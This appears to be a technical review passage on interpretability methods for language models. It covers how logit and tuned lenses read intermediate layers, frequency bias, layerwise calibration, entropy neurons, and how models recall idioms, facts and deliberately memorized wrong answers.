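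*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* measured the offset's effect on ranks in the smallest GPT-2. The offset's scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. At the first layer tested, the logit lens typically ranked the model's own next token 43rd with the offset's scores and 910th without them. Much of the lens's apparent success in this model's early layers therefore came from favouring common tokens.

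The same replication produced a misleading success for the Jacobian lens, which beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers when only the largest 1% of its matrix entries were kept. Across 60 prompts, the lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them generic filler like commas and spaces. Such a lens can score well on ordinary text, where filler is often the right answer, and still be unable to show a rare memorized word.

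### Contexts that a lens cannot tell apart

The tuned lens can hide a rare word even with no marginal bias, because of the loss that trains it. Suppose that N contexts have the same hidden state at some layer, but the later layers, using information from earlier positions, give them different final distributions p₁ to p_N. The lens sees only the hidden state, so it must give all N contexts the same distribution q. Training minimizes the average of KL(pᵢ ‖ q). In that average, q appears only in the term

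−(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) ln q(v) = −Σᵥ p̄(v) ln q(v)

where p̄ is the mean of the N final distributions. The loss therefore depends on q only through p̄, and rearranging gives

average of KL(pᵢ ‖ q) = average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p̄ and positive otherwise, so the lens's best possible output is p̄, the mean of the final distributions.

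For example, take 1,000 contexts that all end in "of". One is Hamlet's "the slings and arrows of", which the model has memorized and completes with "outrageous" at a probability of 0.98. In the other 999, "outrageous" has a probability close to zero and "the" has an average of 0.25. If the lens cannot tell the 1,000 contexts apart, its output for every one of them is:

| Token | Final layer, memorized line | Final layer, other 999 contexts (average) | Lens, all 1,000 contexts |
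|---|---|---|---|
| outrageous | 0.98 | about 0 | 0.00098 |
| the | about 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the one line where the model will produce "outrageous", the lens gives the word a thousandth of its final probability. It gives "the" its usual probability there, although later layers rule that word out. Averaged over the 1,000 contexts, the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones exactly, so the marginal bias is zero.

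Training also does little to correct this. Even if the state contained a clue to the memorized line, using it to separate that line perfectly from the others would lower the average loss by less than 0.008. Improving the translator's predictions for common words might lower the loss more. If the line does not occur in the texts used to train the lens, recognizing it would not lower the training loss at all.

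This example is derived from the loss using invented numbers, so it does not show how often real lenses lose memorized words. Exact ties between contexts are realistic only at the start of the network, where the state at "of" contains just the token and its position. Attention then adds information from other words, which makes the contexts easier to separate. A lens that can separate them only partly will still average over the contexts it cannot distinguish well.

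### Common words in the first layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested how common a tuned lens's top tokens are at each layer. The researchers counted tokens in English Wikipedia and sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by frequency. The ten most common tokens made up about a quarter of the text. They then cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the lens's top token at every layer as the model predicted the next token.

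At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the final layer. Around 80% of these first-layer tokens were no longer the top token at the final layer. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up only about 10% of the early top tokens, and almost none of them were still on top at the final layer. The researchers found similar patterns in the largest GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and call the pattern "Frequency-Conditioned Onset".

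They conclude that the model itself makes statistical guesses. In their account, the early layers have gathered little context, so their best guess is a common word, which later layers refine. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found similar behavior in the final output. The less certain a model is, the closer its output is to the overall frequencies of tokens, and the paper identified individual neurons that move the output towards or away from those frequencies. This does not establish that a first-layer state already contains a guess.

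Alternatively, the lens itself may supply the common words. If a linear map can extract little about the next token from the first-layer state, the translator will learn to output averages, and the top token of an average is usually a common one. A lens that used no information from the state would always rank the same very common token first, so its share from the top ten would be 100%. The observed 75% lies between that and the final layer's 33%, as expected if the lens uses a little of the context.

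The 80% replacement rate is consistent with both explanations. Only a third of the final top tokens are among the ten most common tokens, so a lens that always ranked "the" first would differ from the final top token at least two thirds of the time.

### Whether the ablations decide between them

The paper's appendix gives three arguments that the common words come from the model. The first is that in Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's average probability for each token closely matches the final layer's, even in early layers. The lens therefore does not simply give common tokens too much probability overall. But minimizing the loss also makes the averages match when a lens cannot tell contexts apart, as in the "outrageous" example, so the match does not show that the model was guessing.

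The researchers also argue that a flaw in the lens's training would affect every layer, because every layer uses the same loss, but common tokens dominate only in the early layers. This is evidence against a lens that favours common tokens regardless of the hidden state, but not against one that falls back on average token frequencies when the state gives it little information, since that would also happen mainly in early layers.

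The third and best piece of evidence is the experiment, described earlier, that cut the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was the second most frequent top token in the early layers both before and after the change. If a lens could set each token's score independently, the cut would have lowered the loss-minimizing probability of "the" about a thousandfold, and "the" should almost never have been the top token.

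But a tuned lens cannot set each token's score independently, because it changes the hidden state, which affects every score through the unembedding matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and BERT, word frequency corresponds to a direction in the space of output vectors. If Pythia has a similar direction, then training the lens to predict commas, "of" and "and" would push states along it and raise the score of "the" as well, whatever weight "the" has in the training loss. Reducing the weight of all the common tokens together would test this.

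The ablations therefore don't settle the question. Intervening on the model would test it more directly. If the model's early state really contains a guess of "the", removing whatever the lens decodes as "the" should affect what the later layers do.

Under either explanation, a common word ranked first at an early layer is not evidence that the model has not yet recognized a memorized passage. The state might already identify the line from *Hamlet* in a form that the translator has not learned to turn into "outrageous".

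### Rare tokens that arrive late

A rare token can also appear late when the model does not need to recall anything from its training. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must produce D. They kept the task the same but drew the tokens from different frequency bands of the training data. The table shows how much deeper the readouts converged for the rarest of the four main bands than for the most common, as a share of all layers.

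| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.111 | 0.138 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.277 | 0.209 |

In the 24-layer Pythia 1.4B, the delay is between six and seven layers with the logit lens and about five with the tuned lens. Makou and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on random token sequences, which may have affected the exact figures. But the logit lens, which needs no training, also shows a delay in every model, so the tuned lens's training loss cannot be the only cause. A preference for common tokens is also unlikely to cause the logit lens's delay if that lens gives them too little probability in these models' early layers, as it does in Pythia 6.9B. At least part of the delay probably comes from the models themselves.

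Despite the delay, Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models use different computations to copy rare and common tokens. They searched each model for the connections it needed for the task and found partly different sets for different frequency bands. But when they added the connections found for only one band to a shared core, accuracy on the other bands improved 81 to 97% as much as on that band. They did not test for differences at particular token positions or inside individual components.

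The delay may arise because a rare token starts at a lower probability. Suppose that every layer adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the correct token, ln(p / (1 − p)). A common token that starts at a probability of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.9 and passes one half after two layers. A rare token that starts at one in a million has log-odds of −13.8 and needs ten layers, so its onset is eight layers later even though each layer adds the same amount to both tokens' log-odds.

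A memorized passage with unusual names or old-fashioned words could therefore seem to emerge in later layers than ordinary text simply because its words are rare. To isolate the effect of memorization, a comparison has to match tokens by frequency as well as by word type. It also helps to report how far a token's probability exceeds its average at the same layer. If "outrageous" has an average probability of one in a million across a mixed body of text, a readout of 0.001 after "the slings and arrows of" would be a thousandfold increase, even if "the" still ranked first.

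## Why a middle-layer probability is not a confidence

Suppose the logit lens gives "milk" a probability of 0.7 after layer 20. The model never outputs that distribution, and its training does not directly reward accuracy in it, so the 0.7 does not by itself show the model's confidence in "milk" at that layer. Whether 0.7 is a good estimate depends on what it is compared with.

### Three comparisons and one measure of error

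Researchers can check a readout's probabilities against the model's final-layer output or against the text itself. The tuned lens is trained to match the final-layer output at each position. Calibration usually refers to the second check, where about 70% of the tokens that a readout gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. A readout can pass either check on ordinary text and still fail on memorized text, so researchers studying memorization need to check memorized text separately.

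The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top token, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin b, it takes the gap between the average probability and the share of predictions that were right, then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average probability_b|

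As a made-up example, suppose a readout makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them inside memorized passages, and always gives its top token a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7.

| Probability of the top token | Right, all text | Right, memorized text | Right, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 of 500 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 105 of 450 (23%) |
| 0.7 | 350 of 500 (70%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 300 of 450 (67%) |
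| ECE | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The readout is perfectly calibrated over all the text because its errors on memorized text and on the other 900 predictions cancel. Its probabilities are far too low on memorized text, with an error of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and slightly too high on the rest. If the final layer gives the memorized tokens a probability of about 0.95, the readout also fails to match the final layer on them.

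Even a readout that matches the final layer perfectly can be badly calibrated, because the final layer may be badly calibrated too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested models on human translations of MMLU. The final output of a Llama 3 model had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in 14 other languages.

On memorized text, part of the gap comes from how researchers choose the passages. In passages that pass the 32-token test, the final layer's top token is always right, so any probability below 1 looks too low, even from a perfectly calibrated model. A good weather forecaster would look underconfident in the same way if judged only on days when it rained. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing passages based on how often they occur in the training data, without looking at the model's output.

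### Calibration error by layer

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to measure accuracy and ECE at every layer of four open models: Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their main test was MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They read the state at the end of the prompt, just before the answer letter.

Phi-2 has 32 layers, numbered here from 0. Its accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22, then rose and levelled off at about layer 26. Its calibration error rose from about layer 25 and peaked near layer 28. Over the last three layers, accuracy hardly changed, but the error fell as the probabilities moved much closer to the actual share of right answers. Joshi and colleagues call this a "confidence correction phase" and found similar curves in the other three models. They found no clear correction phase on four other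 datasets, where accuracy kept improving through the layers and they could not separate better calibration from better answers.

The name suggests that the model is overconfident at layer 28 and that its later layers correct this. But the overconfidence could come from the lens, which leaves out everything the last three layers add and applies a normalization fitted to final states. A tuned lens at layer 28 would help separate these explanations. If its probabilities were well calibrated, the state would already contain the information needed for them, and the last layers might only be converting it to the form the output step requires.

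Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls calibration. They took the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the state, scaled them to equal length and averaged them. Adding a small multiple of this vector to the residual stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A vector computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA. The method did not give consistent improvements in Mistral or the two Llama models. Since the vector approximates what the last layers usually add, adding it to an earlier state resembles adding the tuned lens's offset. Some of the improvement may come from supplying a constant that the logit lens leaves out.

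*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* found the same late rise and fall in all nine combinations of three models and three fake-news datasets. Guessing between A and B would give 50% accuracy, but accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 in the 32-layer models, because the top token in the middle layers was often neither letter. If every prediction in a layer is wrong, the ECE equals the average probability of the top token. A high ECE there shows that the readout gives some token a high probability, not that the model is overconfident in an answer. The study repeated its measurements with only the probabilities of A and B, and its main final-layer results changed by at most about 0.05. That check does not cover the middle layers, where limiting the probabilities to A and B should make the most difference.

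In the same study, calibration depended heavily on the text. On one dataset of articles, the final output of Llama 3 8B was right about 87% of the time, with an ECE of 0.016. When the articles were rewritten in the style of other publishers, accuracy fell to about 49% and the ECE rose to about 0.34, because the model remained almost as confident as before. A lens that reproduced this model's output perfectly would be well calibrated on the original articles but badly calibrated on the rewritten ones.

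Even for similar models, the curve depends on which token's probability counts as the confidence. Joshi and colleagues use the top token at each layer, while Zhou and colleagues take the model's final answer and trace its probability back through the layers. Suppose layer 28 gives "B" a probability of 0.9, but the model finally answers "C", which is wrong. The confidence at layer 28 is then 0.9 by the first definition and at most 0.1 by the second. Zhou and colleagues found that calibration in English improved steadily up to the last layer, with no late peak in the error. In most other languages, it was best a few layers before the end, from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. The definition may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Zhou and colleagues also included eight worked examples in their prompts.

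### Entropy neurons

Some units in a language model change how confident the output is but hardly change which token ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* studied these units, known as entropy neurons, in the last feed-forward block. Each one adds a long vector to the hidden state in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The vector adds little to any logit directly, but it makes the hidden state larger, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

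The algebra is simplest for a normalization that only rescales the state, as in the Llama family. Let W include the learned scale, and let u be an update that W ignores completely, so that uW = 0. Then

Norm(h + u) W = (s(h) / s(h + u)) × Norm(h) W

where s is the number that the normalization divides by. If u doubles s, every logit halves. This is the same as raising the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax, from 1 to 2. The ranking stays the same, while the probabilities become more even.

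GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 coordinates, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the output of its unembedding matrix. To test the mechanism, the researchers fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, both with and without holding the normalization's divisor constant. Holding it constant made the change much smaller for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that these neurons were nearly the same before and after post-training in Llama and Mistral models.

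Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, disabled the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium by replacing the divisor in every normalization with a fixed number, then trained the model briefly to adapt. The three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss, and the model became overconfident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from probably about 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

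*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes an experiment close to the case of memorized text, in which GPT-2 Small read the same 100 tokens twice in a row. The model predicted the second copy with much more confidence. When the researchers kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first copy, output entropy fell by up to 70%. So the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence during copying. This slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong. *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that the evidence is limited to exact repeats and short natural phrases. Copying from the prompt is also a different task from recalling training data, so a memorized passage may not activate the same neurons.

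It is unclear how much entropy neurons contribute to the late correction in Phi-2. When Joshi and colleagues removed the weakest 5 to 15% of directions from the model's unembedding matrix, accuracy changed little and ECE fluctuated only slightly. This experiment could not, however, detect the main effect of entropy neurons, which comes from the normalization's divisor and does not depend on those directions. But neurons in the last layer cannot explain a fall in calibration error that begins several layers earlier.

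### Changes of scale and changes of content

A token's probability can fall in the late layers even if the model has computed no evidence against that token. In the invented example below, the probability of "milk" falls from 0.84 to 0.63 in two different ways.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | All logits halved | Only "wine" gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 3.0 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
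| wine | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| the | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Halving the logits changes only their scale. In the last column, the logit for "wine" has risen from 1.0 to about 2.4, so a later layer has added something specific to that word. We could not tell these cases apart by looking only at "milk".

The differences between logits show whether all the logits shrank or only a competitor's grew. When all the logits halve, the lead of "milk" over "wine" falls from 2 to 1 and its lead over "the" falls from 3 to 1.5, so both shrink by the same factor. When only "wine" gains, the lead of "milk" over "the" stays at 3. In models whose final normalization adds a learned offset, the offset's contribution to the logits has to be subtracted first, because the normalization's divisor does not scale it. This check would be useful for studying the late fall in probability seen with some recalled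 facts.

A rise in probability can also come from a change of scale. In the eight-layer trajectory used earlier, "milk" already ranks first at layer 6, and its probability goes from 0.35 to 0.70 at layer 7. A layer that enlarged every logit difference by the same factor could produce that rise without adding any evidence for "milk". If we defined the onset layer as the first with a probability above one half, we would then identify layer 7 as the layer where the word appeared, even though only the scale had changed there.

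### A perfect score for guessing

A readout can have low calibration error and still contain little information. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Marformer* with a small eight-layer transformer that predicts missing ratings on a four-point scale. The transformer is not a language model, but each layer holds a set of rating scores that can be decoded directly, much as the logit lens decodes a hidden state. They compared this direct readout with two tuned lenses, one using only the rating scores and one using the whole state. They measured the calibration error of all three on 316 ratings with a smoothed version of ECE.

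| Readout | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, direct | 0 |
| Layer 4, direct | 0.073 |
| Layer 4, tuned lens on the rating scores | 0.026 |
| Layer 4, tuned lens on the whole state | 0.043 |
| Layer 8, final output | 0.042 |

Layer 0 has the perfect score, although the model has not yet used any of the observed ratings there. Its readout gives each of the four ratings a probability of 0.25. Singh and colleagues count all four probabilities for each prediction, not just the highest, so exactly one in four of the counted ratings is right, matching the predicted probability. But layer 0's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right rating, is ln 4, or about 1.39, compared with 0.83 for the final output. Reporting this loss beside the calibration error would show that the readout is uninformative.

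At layer 4, training the lens reduced the readout's calibration error from 0.073 to 0.026 or 0.043, depending on how much of the state the lens used. The lower figure is better than the final output's 0.042, although the lens was trained to imitate that output. With only 316 ratings, this may be chance, but it illustrates that a lens's calibration error does not measure how far its output is from the final layer's.

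Language models can get good calibration scores for the same reason. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Llama 3 had a lower calibration error in Yoruba (0.082) than in French (0.139). But it answered 51% of the French questions correctly and only 27% of the Yoruba ones, which is barely better than guessing.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to report a token's rank beside its probability. Lincroft and colleagues note that logit-lens charts usually show the top token in each cell with a single number, which may be its probability, its rank or the entropy. With both rank and probability, a reader can see that "milk" stayed first while its probability fell. That would be a reason to check for a change of scale, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes the ranks. But marginal bias and mismatched coordinates still distort ranks, and ranks do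 not measure confidence.

The layer where the top token settles, called the prediction depth, is also not a good substitute for confidence. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to correlate prediction depth with wrong answers in five models. Wrong answers tended to settle later in 97% of the comparisons, but most of the correlations were weak, with 80% below 0.3.

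A second remedy is to fit a temperature Tₖ for each layer k:

calibrated readout at layer k = softmax(logits at layer k / Tₖ)

Researchers can choose Tₖ to match either the final distribution or the actual next tokens, and the two choices can give different values. Zhou and colleagues found that temperature scaling further improved confidence estimates taken from intermediate layers. The tuned lens has no separate temperature, and multiplying its whole translator by a constant has almost no effect because the normalization cancels the scaling. But the translator's offset can lower the readout's confidence as an entropy neuron does, by adding length in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

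A single temperature per layer cannot correct errors that differ between kinds of text. In the first example of this section, the probabilities are too low for the memorized predictions and slightly too high for the others. Because the probabilities are right on average, a temperature fitted to all 1,000 predictions would change little, and the error of 0.45 on memorized text would remain. Entropy neurons also respond to the context, so the scale of the final logits can vary between prompts, and a fixed Tₖ cannot correct for that variation.

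The most direct remedy for a study of memorization is to test the lens on memorized text that was not used to fit it. Chlenski and colleagues split BoolQ into separate parts for fitting and testing. Belrose and colleagues also tested on separate text, but they used a general sample, where errors on a few memorized passages would hardly affect the average. Researchers could fit the translators and temperatures on some memorized passages and report the calibration error, the loss and the divergence from the final layer on others. They would need to remove near-duplicates across the split so that the translators could not learn the tested phrases during fitting.

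Such a test can show how much too low a lens's probabilities are on memorized passages, but not why. A lens might give "outrageous" too little probability because its temperature is wrong, because it cannot distinguish the line from *Hamlet* from other contexts, or because the model has not yet retrieved the word at that layer.

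## Idioms, facts and memorized wrong answers

The idea that a model recalls memorized text in two phases comes from an idiom experiment by Haviv and colleagues. They followed the last word of each idiom through the layers of GPT-2 and BERT. The early layers moved the word to the top of the ranking, and the later ones raised its probability. They inferred from this that the models retrieve memorized words in early layers. Their averages clearly show the two phases, but the inference about early retrieval is much less certain.

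### Choosing the idioms

The researchers collected English idioms from three datasets and a language-teaching website. The last word of each idiom is the target and the rest is the prompt. The researchers removed 55.7% of the idioms, leaving 814. Most of the removed idioms had fewer than four words, and prompts that short often have several good continuations, such as "window", "promise" or "leg" after "break a ___".

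Two smaller filters removed idioms that a model might guess without knowing the phrase. The researchers gave four language models one- to four-word fragments of each prompt and dropped the idiom if at least three models could produce the target from a fragment. They also dropped idioms whose target was too close in meaning to a word in the prompt, as in "boys will be boys".

A model counted as having memorized an idiom if it ranked the target first. BERT received the prompt followed by a blank to fill in and a full stop.

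| Model | Layers | Memorized idioms, out of 814 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 364 (45%) |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 392 (48%) |
| BERT base | 12 | 230 (28%) |
| BERT large | 24 | 305 (37%) |

The researchers used idioms a model failed to complete as one control group and Wikipedia snippets of similar length as another. In every group, they tracked the token the model finally predicted, whether or not it was right. If a model completes "play it by" with "yourself" instead of "ear", the curve for that idiom follows "yourself". Comparing memorized with unmemorized idioms therefore also means comparing right answers with wrong ones.

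### Candidate promotion and confidence boosting

At the first layer of GPT-2 medium, the final word of a memorized idiom had an average rank of about 6,000, compared with about 3,000 for unmemorized idioms. In GPT-2 large, the memorized words moved up the ranking until about layer 20, while their average probability stayed below 0.1. Haviv and colleagues call this phase candidate promotion. In the next phase, confidence boosting, the probability rose steeply and ended above 0.6 in all four models. In the control groups, the probability ended at around 0.2, and the two phases were hard to tell apart.

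The researchers suggest that memorized words start at a lower rank because early layers recognize common word pairs, which raises the rank of many ordinary predictions. An idiom's last word depends on the whole prompt, so recognizing word pairs doesn't raise its rank. Rarity is a less likely explanation, because a word's first-layer rank correlated only weakly with its frequency in every model.

Ranks varied widely between idioms. When the researchers sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters by their curves, 55% fell into a single cluster whose words already ranked fairly high at the first layer. The overall average there was 6,000, so the other idioms must have averaged around 13,000. Much of the long climb in average rank therefore comes from a minority of idioms, but the steep rise in probability appeared in all seven clusters.

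### How much the middle layers add

To test whether these curves distinguish memorized idioms from the rest, the researchers trained simple classifiers on them. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50.

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at each layer | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 77.6 |
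| Final probability only | 79.5 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| Rank at each layer | 63.2 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 |

The classifiers' accuracies of 77 to 85% are not good evidence for a distinctive pattern of recall, because the final probability alone gives 74 to 83%. Adding the probabilities at earlier layers improves accuracy by 0.7 to 6.5 percentage points, and in GPT-2 large the gain is smaller than the variation between test runs. Classifiers that use ranks do much worse, although candidate promotion is defined by ranks. The classifiers seem to detect mainly the model's confidence, which tends to be higher when its answer is right, whether or not the answer was recalled.

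The difference in final confidence may also make the second phase look more distinctive than it is. If two words both have probabilities near zero at layer 20 and end at 0.6 and 0.2, the first has to rise about three times as fast. A better control group would be ordinary predictions that also end above 0.6. In longer passages, Chen and colleagues found a late burst of probability in memorized and unmemorized text alike, which suggests that models produce it whenever they prepare an output.

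### The missing normalization

The readout printed in the idiom paper is

softmax(E h)

where E is the embedding matrix, which these models also use for output, and h is the hidden state. The formula has no final normalization, although GPT-2 normalizes its last state before computing the logits. The printed formula may just be shorthand. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *IdioMem*, the public repository for the idioms and code, refer readers to the paper for the method and do not mention normalization in their description.

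If the experiment did leave it out, the growth of GPT-2's hidden states could produce a phase of rising confidence by itself. Suppose "milk" ranks first at some layer, with a logit 3 higher than those of the other 50,256 tokens, which are all tied. Its probability is

1 / (1 + 50,256 × e⁻³) ≈ 0.0004

If the state then grows fivefold without changing direction, the lead grows to 15 and the probability to about 0.985. "Milk" ranks first throughout, and no layer adds evidence for it. Hidden states in the largest GPT-2 do grow nearly fivefold over most of the network.

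Growth in the states cannot explain the whole result. BERT also showed both phases, even though it normalizes the running sum inside every layer, so its states cannot keep growing in this way. Growth also affects the control groups, but their probabilities rose much less. However, the layer at which GPT-2's probability starts to rise sharply could depend on a detail that the paper leaves unclear. Leaving out the normalization's learned scale and offset could also change the ranks.

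The readout could also make recall seem to happen later than it does because, like the logit lens, it would miss "milk" at a layer that represents the word in different coordinates.

### Switching off feed-forward updates

Haviv and colleagues also tested the early-retrieval claim by intervening in the model, without relying on the readout. A feed-forward block contains many units, each of which adds its own vector to the hidden state:

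feed-forward output = Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the vector of unit j and mⱼ is how strongly the current state activates it. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 units in each layer. The researchers sampled 100 idioms that this model had memorized. They zeroed either the ten largest contributions or all the others, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time.

Removing all but the ten largest contributions in the early layers often changed the predicted word, but the effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. Doing this in the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom and pushed the right word below rank 6,000. In layers 2 to 4, it lowered the word by about 60 places on average. In the upper layers, the word usually stayed first, although its probability fell by up to 33%. Removing just the ten largest contributions had a comparable effect only in the first layer.

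These results fit the two phases well. They show that GPT-2 medium can usually find the right word without most of the feed-forward output of any three neighbouring upper layers. The upper layers may still play a part in retrieval, because several of them might promote the same word, and removing three would leave the rest.

The damage from the early layers is harder to interpret. Every later layer depends on them, so removing nearly all of a feed-forward block's output there could ruin a prediction even if the model retrieves the word much later. Setting outputs to zero can also produce states unlike any that occurred in training. The experiment included only memorized idioms, so it can't show whether recall is especially sensitive to early damage. Running it on ordinary predictions with similar confidence would provide the missing comparison.

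"Early" also somewhat overstates the readout results. In GPT-2 large, the word was still rising in the readout at layer 20 of 36, more than halfway through the network.

The layerwise results cover only GPT-2 and BERT. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested how well much newer models understand idioms in six languages. The models were more accurate on idioms they had memorized, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 benefited less than others. Some models may therefore understand idioms they can't reproduce, but such tests don't show the layer where recall happens.

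### Recalled facts in GPT-2

Haviv and colleagues repeated the readout experiment on facts. They started from a collection of statements that excludes easy guesses, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country as the birthplace of someone called Federico López. They kept the 17,855 statements that ended with a blank and had one listed answer. GPT-2 medium completed 786 correctly, and the other 17,069 formed the control group.

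The recalled facts showed the same two phases. Their probability rose quickly once they came near the top of the ranking, at layer 16 of 24. But their average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers, which did not happen with idioms.

The researchers say this is because factual prompts usually allow more than one good continuation. When they checked 100 prompts by hand, 82 had at least two correct continuations among the model's top five tokens. Spreading probability over several words may therefore be appropriate even when the model has learned the answer.

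Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a similar fall using a readout that includes the final normalization, so a missing normalization is unlikely to be the cause. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They attribute the fall to a mechanism in the last layer that keeps the model from being confidently wrong.

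In their account, many attention heads in that layer attend to the first token of the prompt and add information that favours common tokens such as "and". The feed-forward block then moves the state towards an average of all the output vectors, weighted by token frequency. Undoing both steps raised the final probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. Joshi and colleagues describe a comparable late correction of confidence on multiple-choice questions.

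The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns why confidence falls and the other which parts of the network lower it. Lv and colleagues' own results give some support to the first. GPT-2 small often preferred "not" after these prompts, as in "the capital of France is not". Confidence fell less when the prompt began with one or two completed examples, which made it clearer that a city's name should follow.

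They also call the mechanism universal, which is hard to reconcile with the results for idioms. GPT-2 medium gave recalled idioms an average final probability above 0.6, with no such fall. If the last layer suppresses confident answers, it must suppress them much more after some prompts than after others.

Lv and colleagues also traced how the answer appears in GPT-2 small. "France" becomes visible at the last position after the tenth of 12 layers, and "Paris" overtakes it after the eleventh. Attention heads first copy the country's name from earlier in the prompt, and a feed-forward block then shifts the state towards the capital. When the researchers decoded this block's update by itself, neither word had any noticeable probability, but adding the update to the state put "Paris" ahead. Searching for "Paris" in the separate updates would therefore have missed the most important step.

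Attention heads, like feed-forward blocks, can retrieve facts. One head in the tenth layer could produce the correct capital for some countries, even when the researchers gave it only the input vector for the country's name.

In GPT-2 medium, the capital overtook the country at the sixteenth of 24 layers. Haviv and colleagues also found recalled facts near the top of the ranking at that layer, despite using different prompts and perhaps a different readout. This agreement makes it more credible that the answer emerges there, two thirds of the way through the network. The early layers may prepare what the model needs to find facts of this kind, but the evidence does not show that they retrieve the answer itself.

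### When the memorized answer is wrong

It is hard to tell from idioms and facts whether recall bypasses a model's other computation, because no rule predicts a different answer that researchers could look for inside the model. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on problems with some deliberately wrong answers. A model can reproduce a wrong answer only by memorizing it, so researchers can look for the right answer inside the model to see whether it is still applying the rule.

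One task was four-digit addition. A four-layer model trained on 40,000 sums, 5% of which had answers wrong in every digit, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. The other task used questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" An eight-layer model learned from separate sentences that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It had to combine these facts to answer "Helen", except on questions where the training data gave a wrong name.

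Both models learned the rule first, then eventually reproduced nearly all their wrong training answers while still answering new questions correctly. After 4,000 training steps, the addition model gave the right answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen those right answers. It began to learn the wrong labels only after about 5,000 steps.

The finished model's layers showed the same order. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens, with the final normalization, just before the model produced the first digit of its answer. The table covers only sums whose wrong answers the model had memorized.

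| State decoded | Right digit ranked first | Memorized digit ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| After the third layer | about 50% | about 10% |
| After the fourth and last layer | about 0% | about 100% |

Adding only the two numbers' thousands digits, and ignoring any carry from the hundreds, gives the right first digit about half the time, so the 50% does not prove that the third layer has completed the addition. But even a partial sum comes from applying the rule, and it appears in a model that later outputs the memorized answer.

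For the questions about people, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to recover a given answer from a hidden state. After the sixth of eight layers, a probe recovered the right name for just over 30% of the questions with memorized wrong answers, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Only 320 training questions had wrong answers, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing, so the probe got about 20 of 64 names right. That is too many to be chance, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

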